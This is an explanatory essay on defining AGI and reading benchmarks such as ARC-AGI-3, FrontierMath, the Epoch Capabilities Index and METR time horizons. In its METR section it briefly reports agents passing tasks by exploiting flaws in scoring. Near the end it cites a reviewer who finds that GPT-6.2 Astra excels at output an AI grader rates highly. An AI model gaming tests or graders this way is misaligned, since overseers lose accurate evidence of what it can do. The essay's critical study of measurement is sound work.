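The same is true of the ten equal weights. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and split long-term storage and retrieval, a single entry on McGrew's list, into two domains. If those two counted as one, GPT-5's average would rise from 57% to 61%. *Definitional alignment before capability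 alignment* (2026) rightly distinguishes CHC theory, which psychologists developed independently of any verdict about AI, from the choices made in weighting the domains and adapting the tests for machines, which need to be disclosed. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues scores a system separately on ten faculties, with no single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic faculties. A system's score on each faculty is the percentage of the adult sample that it outperforms.

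The tests should be private to prevent leaks, and independent auditors should check the tasks and the results. The human participants should work under the same conditions as the system, with the same instructions and tools. Each score should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a model can give different answers to the same question and a test of attention may also measure something else. Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to build the tests when they published the framework in March 2026.

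A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the others, and would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each faculty, a standard most adults would not meet. If the ten faculties were unrelated in people, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true share must be larger because, as Fourati points out, human abilities tend to be correlated.

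The two frameworks could disagree about the same memory test. Suppose an AI office assistant saves notes after every conversation and reads them back the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would be inclined to treat the notes as a workaround that hides a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its tools and consider only how well it keeps track of information over time. But they also caution that a system that looks up historical dates online shows that it can search, not that it can remember. Someone deciding whether to hire the assistant needs to know only whether the notes work, but someone predicting whether it could master a new profession also needs to know whether notes can replace learning.

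### Is "general intelligence" a coherent target?

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, rejects the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He argues that evolution fitted our brains to a narrow set of problems, and that we think our intelligence is general only because we rarely think of the problems we cannot handle. Legg and Hutter partly agree, describing the human brain as "quite specialised" for processing information from our senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher on universal intelligence than some learning algorithms do.

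Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A system can be general without being able to solve every possible problem. Most current definitions require only this weaker sense, because their standard is the range of human abilities. LeCun's argument is a good reason to call that standard "human-level", but the standard is still meaningful because testers can check whether a machine does what people do.

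Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether researchers can separate "cognitive" ability from the body and social life, when so much of human thinking draws on physical experience, emotion and other people. If they can't, a definition that excludes physical skill may also exclude part of thinking.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". They also count social skills within several domains, for example by testing whether a system can recognise emotions in faces or tell what another person knows. Burnell and colleagues go further. They make social cognition one of their ten faculties and include control of a body or robot under another, generation. Most of these tests are short, though, and recognising an angry face in a photograph is much easier than calming an angry customer.

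The GPT-5 scores give Mitchell some support. The model scored zero for visual reasoning, where the tasks include rotating shapes mentally and working out how a zip must travel to close a suitcase. Children learn such things largely by handling objects. But the model also earned full marks in mathematics without having a body, which suggests that much mental work can be separated from physical skill, or at least that people have written down enough of their experience for a machine to learn from. One profile from 2025 cannot settle the matter. If later systems master the visual tasks without any physical training, Mitchell's doubt will be harder to sustain.

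In their 2025 paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus on how the goal of AGI affects research more than on whether AGI is possible. They argue that the shared term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and lets researchers put off deciding what a system should be general at and for whose benefit. They would prefer specific and more varied goals, with more disciplines and communities having a say in choosing them.

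A defender of the term AGI can accept much of this and still want to measure breadth, because a system that can do many kinds of work poses problems that people may miss if they track only narrow goals. A company that can move the same system from accounts to recruitment to software may disrupt all three kinds of work at once. Separate definitions can also reduce the confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without people, and "Replacement AI", which would do almost every job better and more cheaply, including physical ones. Any of these might arrive before or after AGI, so a health ministry worried about pathogens could prepare for Pandemic AI without deciding what general intelligence is.

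## What do benchmarks show about the pace of progress?

However AGI is defined, most of the evidence of how quickly systems are approaching it consists of benchmark scores. A score is only the share of a fixed set of tasks that one model got right with a particular harness and budget. We can rank two models if they do the same tasks under the same conditions. If the tasks have stayed private, we can also be fairly confident that neither model memorised the answers.

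A benchmark score doesn't establish that a model can do work outside the test, or that it would succeed consistently on repeated attempts. A low score may be caused by the harness rather than the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so following progress for longer requires switching to new tests.

### ARC-AGI-2

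ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of coloured-grid puzzle as Chollet's original corpus. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2025, it reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the leading models scored below 10%. By July 2026, about sixteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, which matched the previous best, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

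### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static puzzles with small turn-based games, such as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games come without instructions, so players have to learn by trial and error which moves are possible and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

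That score measures how efficiently an AI completes levels compared with a person, not the share of games it solves. For each level, testers divide the number of actions the person needed by the number the AI used, then square the result, up to a maximum of 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1% for the level. An overall score of 63% could come from a system that finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or from one that matched the person on some levels and failed the rest. The person used for comparison is the second-best of ten newcomers to each game. OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

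Models made little progress until the summer. Alberto Romero's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* recounts that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. At the start of September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each move. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in July, it found that the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest moves too. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, "compaction", summarised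 older material instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why he excluded custom harnesses. Using a harness written by hand, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's writers knew about and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

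ARC Prize ran both kinds of test on Astra, using games it had not published, and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning state between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings for how much it reasoned before each move, four of which appear here.

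| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at full effort. The adapter runs also cost less, because the model did not have to keep rediscovering what it had already learned.

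Astra's 62.7% is the right score for comparing it with another company's model, since both models are then tested under the same conditions. The adapter scores are more useful to someone deciding whether to buy Astra, because customers can use the same memory features. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the proper comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, an eightfold rise in eight weeks. Many news reports, including TNW's own, compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead.

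The adapter seems fairer to me than it does to ARC Prize for comparing AI with people. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the minimal interface.

The human testers remembered their plans from one move to the next. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Developers may have trained their later models for this kind of game, because the format had been public since March. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved over its predecessor far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Where a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Astra also came out after the format was public, so its score may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite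 goals, which much of real life lacks.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model may run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. A computer can mark the answer but doesn't check the reasoning, so a model that finds the right answer through a lucky shortcut gets the same credit as one that proves it.

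GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in October 2025. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro later raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch fixed errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If the errors had made it impossible to get credit for a right answer on any of those 19 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old set.

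GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the new set and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of the apparent doubling since March therefore came from the repairs. Fourteen months after Tier 4 was introduced, the AGI Society lists a score of 97.6% for Astra, which corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems.

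The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's models didn't train on FrontierMath's problems, although OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the old Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 it couldn't. With so few problems, the difference could easily be chance, but training on the answers should have produced a higher score on the problems OpenAI could see.

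There are still harder mathematics questions on which to test models. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

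### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Specialists in many subjects wrote its roughly 2,500 short-answer and multiple-choice questions. One question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An ornithologist might know the answer but would fail most of the other questions, so there is no useful score for a typical person. The leading models scored below 10% at launch.

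In mid-2026 Fable 5 led one set of results with 53.3%, The Decoder reported. Part of that score came from Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety filters sent it about 9% of the questions, mostly because they touched on sensitive science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that some evaluators accepted such substitutions while others tried to score Fable 5 alone. The AGI Society reports 57.2% for Astra, but Astra used tools, so the four-point difference doesn't show that it knows more. After twenty months the exam was not saturated, though if it contains errors on the scale of FrontierMath's, the highest achievable score may be well below 100%.

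OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in late November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine tests in the launch graphs, and these four are not among them. The same month, Google launched a test of whether a model gets easy questions right every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the test's 544 elementary prompts, such as naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

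### When the test is at fault

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, was for a long time the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty checks lower a capable model's score, while remembering published fixes can raise it, so a score in the high eighties might partly reflect memory. OpenAI concluded that the test no longer measured coding ability well.

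The scores developers report for their own models also need careful reading. Epoch's scores for OpenAI's models have sometimes differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different subset of problems. None of these would be dishonest, but each can change a score by more than the gap between rival models.

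### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's answer to short-lived tests is to join many of them into one scale. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks. A curve relates each model's ability to its expected score on each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores, relying on models scored on several of the same tests.

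Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. A new model has taken only the hard test and scored 50%. If a is 0.2 for both tests, the old model is 11 points above the easy test's difficulty and 11 below the hard test's. A score of 50% means ability equals difficulty, so the new model is 11 points ahead of the old one. It would probably score about 99% on the easy test, where an even better model would score almost the same.

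Epoch AI fixed the index's arbitrary scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a year's progress of 14 points is about 70% of the gap between those two models. When the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

The values below come from Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, except Astra's, which is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

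| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | Not given |

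Epoch recalculates all the index values when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. Problems with the underlying benchmark scores also affect the index. Developers may publish only flattering scores, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. They may also train their models for popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those models are further behind than their scores suggest.

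### Has progress accelerated since 2024?

Progress has certainly been faster since 2024 than before. Epoch puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. For models without such training, it puts the rate at 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch dated the change to April 2024 and put the rate after that at about 15 points a year. The size of the speed-up is less certain because GPT-4's interval is wide.

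It is harder to say whether progress has kept accelerating. One argument that it has is how quickly models now master new tests. ARC-AGI-2 lasted sixteen months, and six months after ARC-AGI-3's release a model was scoring above 96% at every effort setting in one of its two harnesses. But steady progress would also produce a sudden jump on a single test. If ability rises by 15 points every year, a model that starts at 0.5% on a test with the slope of 0.2 from the example above will score 9% after one year, 67% after two and 98% after three. Its score rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 100%, although ability rises at the same rate throughout.

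The index supports the view that progress has been steady. The record score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Astra. If progress had been accelerating strongly, the later rate should be clearly higher.

A steady rise in index points can mean a rapid rise in the length of tasks that models can complete. If five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, then 14 points a year means tasks about seven times as long every year. The index may also miss a recent acceleration, because many of its tests are near their ceilings and can no longer show large gains. Progress is also faster in some fields than in others. Lee gives Astra 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where it is three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

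A rising index could also reflect skill at tasks that are easy to score. As a check, Epoch tested six models on tasks its staff actually do (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

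## How much real work can current systems do?

Epoch's staff judged models by whether their work was good enough for a colleague. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It times them on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

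The horizon measures how hard a task is by the hours a person would need to do it. People often mistake it for the time a model can run unattended, but a model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than the person did.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and describes its current practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Debugging a complicated system comes closer, because each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

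METR starts by hiring professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and timing them on tasks. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the model and asks them to work as fast as they can. For each task, it takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

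Next, the model attempts each task six times (about eight in the original study, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). A computer scores the attempts, and people review any in which the model seems to have cheated.

METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. With a logarithm, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. We can write the curve as:

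probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. From the shorter horizon to the longer, task length doubles about 3.4 times and the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. The curve therefore predicts 60% success on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes and 40% on tasks of about 9 hours 40 minutes.

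If Opus 4.5's curve were twice as steep, its 80% horizon could rise to about 88 minutes while its 50% horizon stayed the same. Two models with the same 50% horizon could therefore be very different to work with. Extending Opus 4.5's actual curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

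The 50% chance is also an average across tasks of that length, and the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks. The first five rows below use those values. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026).

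| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5–66 h |
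| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 h | Not reliable |

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 in METR's data as of October, down from 5 hours 20 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November, uses METR's evaluations of public models to examine abilities relevant to AI research, and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the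 length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Other estimates of the doubling time range from 89 days to about seven months. Over a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, and an 89-day doubling time multiplies it by about 17.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 since 2023, and 89 since 2024. Growth has been faster recently, so a later start gives a shorter doubling time. It also leaves fewer models to fit, so one unusual release can change the result.

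The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR estimated 165 days since 2023 with its original tasks and 131 days with its new, larger set. On the new tasks, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. These changes made the trend steeper by lowering its start and raising its end. Between GPT-4's March 2023 version and Opus 4.5 alone, the old estimates imply a doubling every 172 days and the new ones every 151 days, though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty.

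I put more weight on the 131-day figure than on the 89-day one because it covers a longer period and METR gives an interval for it, 107 to 161 days. A doubling time of 131 days also means the horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, which agrees with the growth implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The November estimate is somewhat faster.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks the model can't do. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, which is why the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

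Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set were estimated to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the other 26 relied on estimates. Long tasks are expensive to time because somebody has to pay a skilled engineer for days of work that may serve no other purpose. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR accepted that it had to build much longer tasks to keep up with the models.

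Cheating adds to the uncertainty. An agent might pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and testers can count the attempt as a success or a failure, or leave it out. In June 2026, METR reported three different values for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how cheating was scored, and did not consider the figures robust.

Nathan Witkin argues more broadly in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people, and that many of its tasks are too artificial to show whether AI will replace workers. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A computer can score every task, none requires dealing with other agents, and few involve scarce resources or heavy penalties for mistakes.

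Witkin is right that we can't tell from the graph how many jobs a model could do. The growth rate is harder to dismiss. If every human time were twice what it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the trend, though, and METR's human data is weakest for long tasks.

Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth outside software, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

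### What changes when people judge the work

METR's November update includes tasks that require judgement. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR researchers assess it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but models had improved at the task, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

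One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Rewarding a model for choosing a good research question is harder, because the question's value may not be clear for months. Mowshowitz describes a similar imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's assessment, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

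### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, comes closer to ordinary office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's work with a person's, without knowing which is which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human professional on just under half the tasks in the public subset. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks.

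The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released at almost the same time, in October 2025, gave a very different result. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Half the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

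These results come from models at least a generation behind GPT-6 Astra, so neither is a good guide to what the best systems can do now. The gap between them is still informative because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. GDPval supplies a clear brief and the necessary files, and most of its tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. A Remote Labor Index project may require a finished animation or a working game, where one corrupted file or missing scene makes the whole project unacceptable. A model that writes an excellent report may be unable to produce a finished animation or a working game.

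Newer scores come from tests in which a model operates software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 72.6% for the model on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* lists 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows.

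Long workflows are difficult because errors accumulate, and an agent that gets nine steps out of ten right may still leave an invoice unpaid. If an agent has a 91.5% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step workflow about 41% of the time (0.915¹⁰). Agents can sometimes notice and repair mistakes, so their results will often be better than this calculation suggests.

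### Success on employees' own tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks assigned by company staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

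For a rough comparison, we can fit METR's curve to these figures. If we assign each task the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's pace, but it was still far below a working week in October.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam finds a larger gap at 80% success. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch's index into METR horizons are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

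Some of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its contractors have never seen the project, so a two-hour METR task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Naam notes that a specialist might be as much as ten times faster. Dividing his ratios by ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap, which may reflect vaguer instructions and work that is harder to check. Researchers may also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would make the success rate on real tasks rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

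The two growth rates are compatible. On my rough fit, doubling the length of a task cut the odds of success by half in March but by only 37% in October. The curve flattened because agents improved proportionally more on longer tasks. When the curve flattens, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time can grow a lot while the length at which they succeed 80% of the time grows much less, so the gain is less useful to an employer who wants work she doesn't have to check.

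### Why a long horizon may save little time

An agent that writes code quickly doesn't speed up the rest of a software project. A team might spend 40 of every 100 hours writing code and the other 60 deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to customers. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the 40 hours shrink to 10 and the total to 70. The team can then release about 43% more software in the same time. Even if the coding took no time, the increase would be only 67%.

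Failed attempts also take time. Suppose Mei has a five-hour task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. She needs an hour to explain the task and check the result, and if the agent fails, she does the work herself. On average this takes her 1 + (0.5 × 5), or 3.5 hours, a saving of 30%. If explaining and checking take three hours, the average rises to 5.5 hours even though the agent's time horizon is the same, and she would save time by doing the task herself.

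## Can one training measurement track progress?

Benchmarks, time horizons and trials of office work all test a finished system on tasks. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed judging progress by how well a pretrained model predicts data it has never seen. Developers can measure this before post-training begins.

Pachocki thinks that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning draw out abilities the model already has. He also expects prediction scores to stay informative as benchmarks saturate. OpenAI has tracked these scores for years. It published its internal scores, even though competitors can use them to see where it stands, because Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure.

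### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model processes text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers run it on held-out data, meaning data that the developer kept out of training, and look up the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The cross-entropy loss, L, is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over all N tokens:

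L = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i, given all earlier tokens)

Perplexity = e^L

Suppose the last line of a short program begins with the tokens "return", "total" and "/".

| Actual next token | Probability the model assigned | Loss (−ln P) |
|---|---|---|
| return | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| total | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| / | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The average loss is 0.768, which gives a perplexity of e^0.768, or 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that narrowed each choice to ten equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

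The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. If the model had given "total" a probability of 0.01, the perplexity would have been 6.3.

Pachocki calls a pretrained model a "compressor" because good prediction allows good compression. A compression program can use shorter codes for tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. Ideally, a token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one quarter takes two. The three tokens above would take about 3.3 bits in total.

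### The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, so converting its figures to perplexity requires knowing the base. The standard formula, as in *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation*, uses natural logarithms. OpenAI probably used them too, since it treats log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss as the same quantity. GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 would mean a perplexity of 2.69 with natural logarithms, or 1.99 with base 2.

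The table also gives the typical probability that each model assigned to the correct token. This is the geometric mean, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability | Ability OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
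| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% | None |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open mathematics problems |
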